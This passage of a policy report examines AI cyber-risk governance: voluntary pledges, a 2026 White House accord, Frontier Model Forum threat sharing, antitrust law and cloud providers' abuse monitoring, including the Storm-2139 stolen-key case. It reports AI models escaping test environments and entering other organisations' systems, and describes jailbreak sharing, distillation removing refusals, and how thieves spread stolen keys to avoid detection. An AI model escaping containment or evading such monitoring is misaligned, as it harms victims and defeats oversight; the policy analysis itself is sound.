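A company could do excellent security work in private and still score zero here, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish how they kept their word, and a detailed account of their defences could help a thief. But Wang and colleagues note that at least one company met each of the three indicators on weights, so the others could probably say more without endangering themselves. This is reasonable for a statement such as "we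 run an insider threat programme", which would be of little use to a thief, though a company could publish that statement without running a good programme.

The scores also cannot show whether the commitments changed what the companies did. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they would have done anyway to attract customers. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better. Measuring an effect would have required knowing what each company did before it signed.

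They recommend that future commitments name a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it, vary with each company's role, and require public reports, perhaps six months after signing. The point about roles matters especially for cyber risk. A promise to protect model weights means little from a company that mostly builds products on other companies' models, while a cloud provider might usefully promise something about the accounts it hosts.

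### A pledge whose results outsiders could measure

The chemical industry offers better evidence on whether a pledge changes behaviour, because US law required many plants to report how much toxic material they released. The industry's reputation suffered badly after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. In 1989 the main US trade association started Responsible Care, a set of principles and management codes on pollution, safety and dealing with neighbours. Members had to adopt it, but in its early years it had no independent checks of their performance and no explicit penalties for falling short.

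*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used the reported releases to compare members with other chemical companies. It found no sign that the programme made members improve faster, and they even seemed to improve more slowly than non-members. Companies that polluted more for their size and line of business were also more likely to join.

King and Lenox concluded that opportunism can defeat even a strong industry programme if it has no explicit sanctions. A company with a poor record has the most to gain from joining a respectable association, and if nobody checks its performance, it can free ride on the reputation of members with better records.

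The comparison has limits. Companies were not randomly assigned to the programme, so members may have differed from other companies in ways the researchers could not fully account for. Toxic releases are also a poor measure of some of the programme's other aims, such as better emergency planning. And chemical companies had spent years building plants that were expensive to change, while a software company can change a default setting for every customer in an afternoon. Still, the study shows that membership figures can mislead. CISA's pledge grew from 68 to more than 250 signatories, but that growth would have looked just as impressive if companies had joined for the same reasons as the chemical companies.

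The association later began requiring members to have independent auditors certify their management systems. Companies still have an incentive to cheat, but those that expect an audit have to do more than sign the pledge.

### The White House accord of September 2026

The promise of an outside auditor is also the main advance in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Of the three largest cloud providers, only Google took part. The signing followed embarrassing disclosures. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had reported incidents of their own, according to Infosecurity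 Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

Apart from the signatures, the text fills a single page. It sets out four steps for each company:

1. Run internal controls that monitor models in training and in use, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. Give an internal team the job of checking that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
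3. Have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the controls.
4. Designate an independent committee of the board to oversee this work and receive the reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. In the text quoted by IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, they wrote that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time, and that they were committed to them either way.

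Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it lacks the usual parts of a binding scheme, such as penalties, a federal agency to supervise compliance and a way to certify companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also names no common auditor or single testing method. Two companies could therefore both report a clean audit after very different examinations. One auditor might spend months trying to make a model break out of its test environment, while another might read the company's written procedures and interview a few managers.

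Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the arrangement for auditors a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit them. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited assessments of AI systems and would gain from stricter rules on who may do the work, but the question is a good one. The AI company selects and pays its auditor, so an auditor that wants to keep a large client has a reason to be lenient. Accountants face the same temptation, but they work under published standards, and regulators can punish them.

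The auditors' reports go to the board, and none of the four steps includes publishing them. If the companies keep them private, anyone who repeats the work of Wang and colleagues in a year would again have to rely on what each company chose to disclose. The steps are also the same for OpenAI and for Nvidia, whose main business is chips. And they concern the companies' control over their own models, so a company could carry out all four without helping a hospital install its patches.

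### The first dates for the accord

In early October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities. The White House's AI task force had adopted its charter by mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that members of the task force met the companies on 3 December and that the White House then announced the first deadlines. SpaceX, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI took part in the meeting.

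| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These dates make the accord considerably stronger. In September nobody could have said when a company had failed to hire an auditor, but from 1 January 2027 anyone can ask each company for its auditor's name. But the deadlines cover only preparations. A company would meet the first deadline even if it hired a small consultancy on 31 December, showed it a single product and kept the findings private. The task force set no date in that announcement for finishing an audit, and it promised only to "aim" for a board committee meeting.

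The companies' regular meetings also carry antitrust risk. Plaintiffs have already filed suits over the AI developers' alleged coordination to "pace" development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Agreeing on what an auditor should test is easier to defend than agreeing on when to release products, but the companies' lawyers may still prefer standards that commit them to little.

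### How a voluntary promise can become a legal duty

Breaking a voluntary pledge can lead to penalties in the United States, even if the pledge itself sets none, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, including by making false claims about their own conduct. In 2011 Google settled a case over its privacy promises by accepting an order not to misrepresent its privacy practices or its compliance with privacy and security programmes. The next year it paid $22.5 million, without admitting fault, after the FTC accused it of breaking that order. The FTC said Google had tracked users of Apple's Safari browser with certain cookies after telling them it would not. The FTC also cited Google's claim to follow an advertising industry group's voluntary code.

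The case depended mostly on a specific statement that investigators could show to be false. "We have hired an independent auditor" is much easier to disprove than "we develop our technology safely." If the companies publicly claim to have met the accord's deadlines, they will therefore take on more legal risk than they did by signing it. But the FTC would have to decide to bring a case, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of the four officials who lead the Super Intelligence Force.

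Governments can also use their purchasing power to get companies to follow voluntary standards. In 2022 the White House budget office told federal agencies to obtain signed statements from their software suppliers that the suppliers followed practices drawn from NIST's voluntary framework for secure software development. Companies could still ignore the framework if they were willing to give up federal sales. A supplier that knowingly lies to the government to get paid can face heavy damages. This pressure depends on government policy, though, and in January 2026 the budget office withdrew the general requirement as too burdensome and let each agency decide what to ask for.

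Private contracts can do the same without government involvement. Visa, Mastercard and other card companies wrote a common security standard, and shops that take cards accept it in their contracts with the banks that process their payments. After thieves stole the data of about 40 million cards from the retailer Target in 2013, Target agreed to pay up to $67 million to banks that had issued Visa cards. A customer big enough to bargain with an AI developer, such as a bank, could likewise insist on seeing the auditor's report before renewing its contract. But a small clinic has to accept the standard terms, and the victims of an attack usually have no contract with the developer.

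The most durable route is a statute. In 2018 the UK government published a voluntary code of practice for makers of internet-connected devices such as cameras and doorbells. Too few makers followed it, and Parliament turned its top three points into law. Since April 2024 makers may not sell such devices in the UK with universal default passwords, must tell people how to report flaws and must state how long they will supply security updates. Fines for breaches can reach £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The voluntary code still helped, because it gave the drafters a tested text and gave makers several years to prepare. CISA's pledge also asks makers to reduce default passwords, but signatories that keep them face no fine.

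In the 2023 White House commitments, the companies promised to follow them until regulations on the same issues took effect. Instead, the commitments outlasted a more formal measure, Biden's executive order on AI. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but nobody withdrew the commitments.

Several US states have since passed their own laws. Crowell & Moring report that these require developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents, that Illinois requires safety audits, and that new California laws set up a process for validating AI auditors. That process could partly answer Desai's question if the accord's companies choose auditors who have passed it. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require internal risk management and independent evaluation much like the accord's. If it passes, companies that have carried out the accord properly will have little left to do, while their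 less careful competitors will have to bear the same costs. This gives the careful companies a reason to support the bill.

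## The Frontier Model Forum: sharing threat information between rival AI developers

The White House accord covers each company's control over its own models. But an attacker whom OpenAI bans can open an account with Anthropic, which may not recognise him unless OpenAI shares what it learned. Six rival developers have signed a separate agreement for such cases through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit.

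OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Forum in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum had the same six members in June 2026, when its director described its work to a congressional subcommittee in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026). They include the three largest cloud providers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but not xAI or the Chinese companies that publish many of the best open-weight models.

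By then the Forum had allocated more than $10 million to research on AI security and evaluations. Through its AI-Cyber Workstream, members' experts try to agree on which attacks to prepare for, how to test models for them and when a model's abilities become dangerous. They are far from settling the last question. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the safety policies of twelve AI companies, and every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept.

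### What the members agreed to share

All members of the Frontier Model Forum signed the information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information the agreement covers.

| Kind of information | Example | What another member could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities in AI models and their safeguards | A jailbreak | Try it on its own model and block it |
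| Threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them | Signs that identify an attacker | Search its own logs for them |
| Capabilities of concern | Evidence that a model can carry out cyberattacks | Test its own model for the same ability |

The agreement's definition of threats has a gap. It covers a criminal who tricks a model into helping him, because he has manipulated the model. It is less clear whether it covers a criminal who pays for an ordinary account and gets help attacking a hospital without any trick, because the target is then the hospital rather than the model.

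Only members may receive the information, and they may use it only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, such as detecting threats, testing models and repairing a member's own systems. A member may use a rival's jailbreak report to strengthen its own model, but not to tell customers that the rival's model is unsafe.

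The agreement is voluntary. As the Forum describes it, it enables members to share information but does not require them to, so a member that never shares anything apparently still complies. The text is not public, and a participant in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* pointed out that outsiders therefore cannot tell whether or how anyone would enforce it.

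The Forum has published little about the results of this sharing. In February 2026, the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had "successfully shared" information of the agreed kinds, including security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. Members had also used the agreement to develop test data and guidance for handling requests that could serve either attackers or defenders. In May the Forum added that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements". It did not publish how many reports members had exchanged, how quickly they had exchanged them, or what any member had fixed. Secrecy is a weak reason for omitting such figures, because attackers would learn almost nothing from a yearly count of reports, or of accounts that one member closed because of another's warning.

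The best-documented use of the channel protects the members' business as well as the public. In April 2026, people familiar with the matter told reporters that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation", in which a competitor trains its model on a stronger model's answers without permission. OpenAI confirmed that it took part, and Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. Hindustan Times, citing an anonymous source, reported that US officials estimate the practice costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit. It is also a security problem because, as Meserole told Congress, the copy can acquire the original's cyber skills without its refusals. The members' commercial interest makes it easier to believe that they share this information, but it is weak evidence of how much they share about threats that would harm only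 others, such as hospitals.

### One warning from developer to developer

Suppose a Forum member, A, notices an account whose user claims to be a security tester. The user has A's model scan thousands of remote-access points and write malware. A's investigators conclude that the story is false and close the account. They now have the user's name and email address, the IP addresses he used, the malware, the text of his cover story, and records that name several victims.

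A removes what other members do not need, including the victims' names and any unrelated conversations. It then sends the others indicators, details that can help them recognise the same attacker elsewhere. In this case the indicators are one internet address, a digital fingerprint of the malware and the wording of the cover story. A second member, B, searches its logs for them.

B has 10 million active accounts, and 20 of them belong to the same criminal group. The address comes from a commercial service that many people use to hide their location, so it matches about 1,000 innocent accounts (0.01%) as well as 15 of the group's. If B banned every matching account, nearly 99% of the bans would hit innocent users. B therefore checks for the cover story too. If 12 of the 15 criminal accounts used similar wording, and only one in a thousand of the innocent matches did, B is left with about 13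 accounts, 12 of them criminal, which one person can review in an afternoon.

The cover story made the warning useful, but it is also a customer's private text, and A's lawyers might prefer to delete it. If A removes too little, it exposes people's conversations to a competitor, but without the cover story B gets only a list of a thousand people it knows nothing about.

### Where the warning fails

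B can search only what it has kept. Some business customers pay for services under which the developer does not store their conversations. When a model runs on a cloud provider's platform, the provider may hold the relevant logs and the developer may never see them. Companies also record events differently. If A records whole conversations and B keeps only single requests, B may be unable to detect a pattern that A saw over three hours. Security teams have a common format, STIX, for exchanging internet addresses, file fingerprints and similar data, but it was not designed for conversations with AI models.

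Privacy law makes sharing slower and less certain. In the European Union, even an IP address can count as personal data, so a company needs a legal basis to pass it on. Security is often a sufficient basis, but somebody has to check. If the group changes addresses every two days and A's lawyers take three days to approve sharing one, B receives an address that the group has already dropped. The criminals can replace their malware almost as easily, especially with a model to rewrite it. Their habits, such as dividing a forbidden task into harmless-looking steps, last longer, but these are harder to describe in a form that B's software can search for and are more common among innocent customers.

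A developer that warns its rivals about an attacker also gives them commercially useful information. Explaining how it caught the attacker shows them how its monitoring works, and mentioning that "our largest hospital customer complained" helps them identify a customer to poach. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will limit what they share if it exposes them to regulatory reporting requirements. Several US states now require developers to report critical incidents, so this concern is plausible. The Forum's brief recommends keeping early warnings between companies separate from formal reports to an authority. That would make members more open with each other, but regulators would learn less about near misses.

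Even a perfect warning may not reach the people who need it. Meserole says the operators most exposed to AI-assisted attacks are small organisations in water, energy, healthcare and local government, and none of them belongs to the Forum. B can close the criminals' accounts, but it cannot tell a clinic that its password has been stolen unless someone passes that information on. Meserole would strengthen the channels that already serve each sector rather than build new ones.

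### Why firms under-share

*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models firms that can learn from each other's security work. Sharing lets each firm reach the same level of security for less money. But each firm does better still if it receives the others' information and withholds its own, so without an added incentive the firms renege on sharing and invest too little in security.

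In a simple version, two developers each need 12 units of knowledge about attackers, and half of what either collects is useful to the other. Without sharing, each must collect all 12 units itself. If they share, each needs to collect only 8, because it receives the remaining 4 from its partner. If one of them then stops sharing, it still receives 4 units and avoids the legal reviews and the risk of leaks that come with sharing. Its partner is left with only 8 units. If the partner collects the missing 4 itself and keeps sharing, the developer that stopped receives 6 units instead of 4. If the partner also stops sharing, both must again collect all 12 themselves.

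In the full model, firms that share information also cut their own security spending, so overall security can rise or fall. An AI developer that relies on its rivals' warnings may, for example, hire fewer investigators and so have fewer warnings to send.

In a group of six, each member can notice if another never contributes, but only that member's own staff know whether it is withholding findings or has none. The largest developers also see the most abuse, so they are likely to share more information than they receive even if every member is honest.

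American financial firms have been sharing threat information for longer, having set up the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC) in 1999. By its own count, its members now hold about $100 trillion in assets in 75 countries. Members can submit reports anonymously, so a bank can warn the others about an attack without revealing that it was the victim. The Forum could hardly offer the same protection, because if a report described a flaw in an unusual feature of a model, the five recipients would know whose model it was.

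FS-ISAC's size shows that competitors will join a sharing body and keep it going for decades, but not how many of them contribute. In another scheme, far fewer contributed than joined. In 2016 the US government opened Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service that passes threat indicators between companies and agencies. Two years later, Nextgov reported that only six organisations outside the federal government were contributing, while far more were receiving. Most participants were free-riding, as in the library example, and they depended heavily on one member. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found in 2024 that the number of indicators shared had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because one federal agency stopped sending them.

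The Cyber Threat Alliance, in which security companies exchange intelligence, requires every member to contribute a minimum amount. The Forum's published descriptions mention no such rule. A company could meet a minimum by sending worthless data, and the Forum is right to worry about sending its members too many useless reports. It could reduce that risk by counting toward the minimum only reports that another member found useful.

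A stronger body might be able to compel contributions. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes reports that the three companies were planning their own standards body modeled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA can fine or expel its members, and expulsion is a serious threat because the law requires most brokers to belong. An AI standards body would have much less power over developers if they could leave without consequence.

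### The 2015 Act and its lapses

Companies that share threat information in the United States have had legal protection since the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015, not to be confused with the agency CISA). Sharing is voluntary, but the Act protects companies from lawsuits over sharing indicators with the government or each other, provided that they first remove personal information they know to be unrelated to the threat. It also contains an antitrust exemption and keeps commercial information given to the government confidential (Brown, 2026, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*).

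Congress wrote the Act to expire after ten years and has since renewed it only for short periods.

| Period | Status of the Act |
|---|---|
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed during a government shutdown |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force again |
| 31 January to 2 February 2026 | Lapsed |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force again, with protection backdated to cover the gaps |
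| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | In force under a stopgap funding law |

As of 23 November 2026, the Act was still due to expire on 11 December (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). Banks, utilities and other industries were asking Congress to extend it to 2035 through the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). A long extension has support in both parties. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked it because he wants the law to forbid officials from pressing social media companies to remove speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

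The lapses do not seem to have stopped much sharing. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* described the effect of the 2025 gap as limited, and Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change". He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or sharing more. This is plausible, because a company with working channels and experienced lawyers can carry on for six weeks, while a newcomer has to persuade its board to accept a legal risk for a benefit that mostly goes to others. Daniel's members are also in the business of sharing intelligence, so they may be the last to stop.

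More depends on the Act now than when Congress passed it. In July, industry associations warned that its expiry would endanger Gold Eagle, the Treasury's new clearinghouse for using AI to find and patch vulnerabilities (Federal News Network, *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December*, 2026).

It is unclear how much of the information covered by the Forum's agreement falls under the Act. The address and the malware in A's warning are the kind of indicator Congress had in mind. A jailbreak may count as a way of defeating a security control, though the drafters were not thinking of language models. Daniel believes the existing definitions could cover much of what is needed for AI, but wants Congress to add distillation attacks. Information about biological weapons, which the agreement also covers, is not about cybersecurity. A report that a member's unreleased model can find flaws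 in browsers is as much information about a future product as about a threat.

### Why a joint delay is riskier than a shared indicator

Without the Act, companies would still have a fairly good antitrust defence for sharing indicators. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, and courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing harm to competition against benefits. In 2014 the Department of Justice and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Such information is technical, and knowing which server an attacker used does not help rivals raise prices.

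Courts treat some kinds of agreement, such as those to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output, as illegal "per se", without weighing any benefits. If two developers agree that neither will release its new model before March, customers have to wait for both models, and a judge could see the agreement as an ordinary restriction of output.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, by the lawyer Nicholas Felstead, applies this distinction to a 2023 proposal by Alaga and Schuett for "coordinated pausing". When one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its rivals would also pause work on similar models. The legal risk depends on how they arrange it. If each developer decides alone, perhaps under public pressure, there is no agreement to challenge. If they sign a contract to pause together, they risk per se condemnation. Alternatively, each could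 sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would tell all of them when to stop. A court might treat these closely linked contracts as one agreement, though the arrangement looks safer because the rivals promise each other nothing.

Good intentions may not protect such a pact in court. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding because low bids led to unsafe buildings. The court would not accept the defence that competition itself was harmful. Developers could reply that judges sometimes hesitate to apply the per se rule to unfamiliar arrangements, as Felstead notes. They might win, but few companies would want to be the test case, particularly now that plaintiffs are suing over the alleged agreement to "pace" development.

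This is a problem in the assurance game, where each developer withholds a risky model only if it is confident that the others will too. The most reassuring statement, "we will hold back if you do", would also be the one that most resembles an illegal agreement. A lawyer would advise each company to announce its own policy separately and let its rivals draw their own conclusions, but this gives them much less assurance.

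The Forum's third kind of information, capabilities of concern, is the most likely to raise antitrust problems. If one member warns the others about a dangerous capability in its next model, and all six then postpone their releases, a plaintiff could argue that the warning was an invitation to coordinate the delay. The 2015 Act would probably not protect them, because it expressly does not permit competitors to exchange information about future competitive plans.

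### Would legal reform produce more sharing?

Felstead proposes that the government make safe collaboration easier, through new laws modelled on existing ones for information sharing and joint research, and through guidance from regulators.

A new information-sharing law could settle whether the protection that the 2015 Act gives to ordinary indicators also covers jailbreaks, distillation attempts and biological threats. This would help most with newcomers, such as the companies outside the Forum that it has wanted to start sharing with since February 2026. It would help the existing six less, because they signed their agreement under the current law. It would not stop free riding either, because a member that is allowed to share still benefits from withholding information. Congress would also have to define distillation carefully. Developers have a legitimate reason to warn each other about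 copying, but if they jointly refused to serve a cheaper competitor, they could be organising a boycott in the name of safety.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, which covers joint research, guarantees that courts will use the rule of reason for qualifying ventures. If the partners notify the government, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses instead of the usual triple damages. Similar protection would suit joint testing. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, but only on models already released. Legal protection might persuade them to test each other's models before release, when the developer could still act on a bad result, although they would also have to trust a rival with their secrets. This protection would not cover an agreement to delay releases, because the 1993 law generally excludes agreements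 that restrict how partners market their own products.

Guidance would be quicker, since regulators can issue it without Congress. Meserole, who runs the Forum and so has an interest in the answer, has also asked for clarity on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. His request is modest, since companies need to know what the rules are to follow them. But guidance binds mainly the regulators who write it, and they can withdraw it, as they did in 2024 with their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. State attorneys general could still sue, and so could private plaintiffs, who bring most antitrust cases.

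All these reforms remove obstacles to sharing, but none gives developers a new reason to share. Congress could create one by, for example, limiting the protection to developers that contribute to the common pool and publish yearly totals of the warnings they have sent, received and acted on. Some companies would inflate their totals, but outsiders could at least question them.

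## Cloud providers as gatekeepers: the Storm-2139 case and customer checks

When a criminal uses an AI model through a cloud provider, the provider can close the account without waiting for a warning from the model's developer. Microsoft did this to a group it calls Storm-2139, which sold stolen access to AI models on Microsoft's cloud. The group's customers used the models to make sexual images rather than to attack computers, but such a group could just as easily sell access to people who want help with hacking.

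### Storm-2139: stolen keys and a lawsuit

A company that builds a hosted model into its software often identifies itself to the cloud provider with an API key, a long string of characters that works like a password. In late July 2024 Microsoft discovered that people were using stolen customer keys to make prohibited content with the Azure OpenAI Service, through which it offers OpenAI's models. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) traces some of the keys to companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, but Microsoft could not establish how the group had obtained them all.

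Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a small supply chain in which "creators" wrote the tools, "providers" adapted them and sold access, often in several price tiers, and "users" made images with them. Many were intimate pictures of celebrities who had not consented. Microsoft put the number of harmful images in the thousands.

Microsoft cut off the group's access and strengthened its safeguards. On 19 December 2024 it also sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. The court issued a restraining order and an injunction that let Microsoft seize a website the group depended on. *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*, by Masada, a Microsoft lawyer, announced the case on 10 January 2025, when the court unsealed it. Masada expected the website to yield evidence about who ran the operation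 and how they made money.

The publicity helped too. Members of the group speculated online about who the unnamed defendants were, and several suspected members wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. Others posted the lawyers' names, personal details and photographs. On 27 February Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had identified two more people, in Illinois and Florida, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It was also preparing to refer the case to police in the United States and abroad.

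Microsoft sued under laws against hacking, racketeering, trademark abuse and the circumvention of copyright protection, none of which Congress wrote with AI models in mind. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) lists the lawsuit as a trademark case.

Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a later summary of the company's cases, claims that the action cut off the group's revenue. It gives no figure for that revenue or for any abuse that continued, and it mentions no arrests, convictions or damages in the case. It does report prison sentences in Egypt for people behind a phishing service that Microsoft had disrupted a month before it sued Storm-2139. Microsoft also called its action a powerful deterrent, mainly because the group's members had panicked, but frightened criminals may become more careful instead of giving up.

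Microsoft had good commercial reasons to act against Storm-2139, because the group was stealing from its customers and shutting the group out cost Microsoft no sales. A criminal who opens an account under a false name and pays the bills is a harder test of a provider's willingness to act, because the provider loses money by closing the account.

### What a provider can see, and what it can do

How much a cloud provider can see depends on whether a customer rents machines to run its own software or sends requests to a model that the provider hosts.

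| Service | What the provider can usually see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Rented machines | Identity and payment details, number and type of chips, hours of use, network addresses and volume of traffic | The customer's programs, data and conversations with a model |
| Hosted model with standard monitoring | Identity, payment and volume of requests, plus prompts and answers for a limited time | What the customer does with the answers elsewhere |
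| Hosted model with monitoring switched off | Identity, payment, volume of requests and whatever automatic filters catch at once | A stored record of prompts and answers |

Network traffic can reveal some attacks even when the provider cannot read the customer's data. A rented machine that tries to log in to thousands of unrelated computers is probably attacking them, whatever program it runs. But a machine on which someone asks a model to search for flaws in a downloaded copy of a database looks like any other busy machine.

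According to Microsoft's 2025 description of its Azure service, automatic filters checked each request and answer. A second system looked for patterns, such as frequent flags on one customer's requests. Microsoft employees could then read the flagged material and decide whether the customer had broken the rules. If so, they emailed the customer, who normally had a chance to explain or fix the problem before Microsoft suspended the account.

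The standard filters covered hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. They suited a case about sexual images, but none of these categories covers malware or break-ins. An optional filter checked for jailbreaks. But a criminal who asks for help "testing" a network may not need a jailbreak, and a professional security tester might send the same request, so spotting this kind of misuse takes more than recognising forbidden words or images.

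Suppose a design firm normally asks a hosted model for 200 images a day, all in office hours. One night its key makes 5,000 requests from addresses in six countries. The provider can do four things:

- verify, by phoning the firm to ask whether the requests are its own
- limit the key to its usual 200 requests a day
- suspend the key and issue a new one
- preserve the records before it deletes them automatically, so that a court or the police can use them later.

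Stolen keys are harder to notice if thieves use each one lightly. The same 5,000 requests spread over 100 firms would raise each firm's use from 200 a day to 250, an increase that a busy day could also cause.

Preserving evidence is easy to overlook. Microsoft kept prompts and answers for up to 30 days, but it sued almost five months after discovering the abuse. Unless somebody saved them, the records from July 2024 would have been gone by the end of August. The images lasted longer and, unlike stolen passwords or malware, carried labels showing which service had made them. According to Tech Edition (2025), Microsoft traced the group using such labels and publicly available information.

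No single provider could see the whole operation. Microsoft's complaint also describes apparently stolen keys for Google's cloud and tools aimed at several other companies' AI services. The group stored images on a computer hosted by Amazon and sent traffic through Cloudflare. If Microsoft had warned Google early, Google could have searched for the same people. The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement might now cover such a warning, but it dates from March 2025, after Microsoft had filed its amended complaint.

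### Who watches a model on somebody else's cloud

OpenAI made the models that Storm-2139 abused and trained them to refuse some requests. In the service Microsoft described, Microsoft filtered what passed through it, and Microsoft's employees reviewed flagged requests. Microsoft's rules required customers to detect fraudulent users of their products and put strong limits on what people could enter and receive.

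The third layer is the least certain. If a small company builds a chatbot for 10,000 people, Microsoft may see only the company's account, and the company may employ nobody to look for criminals. Microsoft can suspend the company, but that would cut off the honest users along with the criminal.

Other clouds have divided the work differently. According to Amazon's 2025 documentation for Bedrock, its service for selling access to many developers' models, those developers could not see customers' prompts or the models' answers. Amazon checked for abuse automatically, without human review. Google's cloud also used automatic checks for its own Gemini models, but it could log suspicious prompts for staff to examine, and some customers could get an exemption. In November 2025, Microsoft added Anthropic's Claude models to Foundry, its current platform for AI models, but they ran on Anthropic's infrastructure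 under Anthropic's data terms.

Under those terms, Anthropic could investigate a suspicious Claude customer who came through Foundry, but Amazon had to notice the same customer on Bedrock. A developer that does not hold the records cannot keep a joint promise to "monitor misuse" on its own. A useful commitment would name the company that reviews requests on each platform and set a deadline for it to warn the other company.

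Microsoft also let approved customers turn off its abuse monitoring if they handled sensitive or legally protected data and the risk of misuse was low. It then stored none of their prompts or the answers they received. A hospital may need this to protect its patients' records. But if criminals stole the hospital's key, Microsoft would have much less evidence of what they did with it.

### "Governing Through the Cloud"

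The proposal by Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, is more ambitious. It would have cloud providers help governments to enforce rules on AI developers, much as banks help to enforce rules against money laundering. Governments would otherwise depend largely on what the developers choose to report. Heim and colleagues give providers four roles:

1. As securers, they protect models and data from theft and important services from attack.
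2. As record keepers, they note who uses how much computing power.
3. As verifiers, they check customers' identities and some facts about what the customers run.
4. As enforcers, they limit or refuse service to customers who break the rules.

The idea works best for training, because training a frontier model takes an amount of computing that is hard to hide. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set its initial reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take nearly 8,000 years to reach that threshold, so a developer that wants to finish in about three months needs some 30,000 chips. A cloud provider would notice renting out that many, and it can add up the hours from its own bills.

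Heim and colleagues think providers can probably also tell training from inference (the ordinary use of a finished model) without reading the customer's data, because the two make different demands on the machines. Providers cannot currently check finer details in this way, such as what data went into a model or whether the developer ran a safety test. "Confidential computing", which encrypts data so that even the company that owns the machine cannot read it, might let customers prove such details without revealing anything else, but that needs more research.

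The proposal has a gap when it comes to cyber risk. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against AISI's simulated company network cost only $168, a normal cloud bill for a small business, so a provider can learn almost nothing about an attack from the amount of computing it uses. Heim and colleagues also limit their main proposal to providers that rent out flexible computing power, though they think the four roles could help with ready-made hosted models as well. The main proposal would therefore not cover the abuse by Storm-2139.

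Cloud oversight can still matter for cyber risk before a model is released, because a government that knows who is training a very large model can ask for tests first. Once thousands of customers have access to the model, someone has to monitor their requests or behaviour as well as their computing hours.

### The customer-identification rule that stalled

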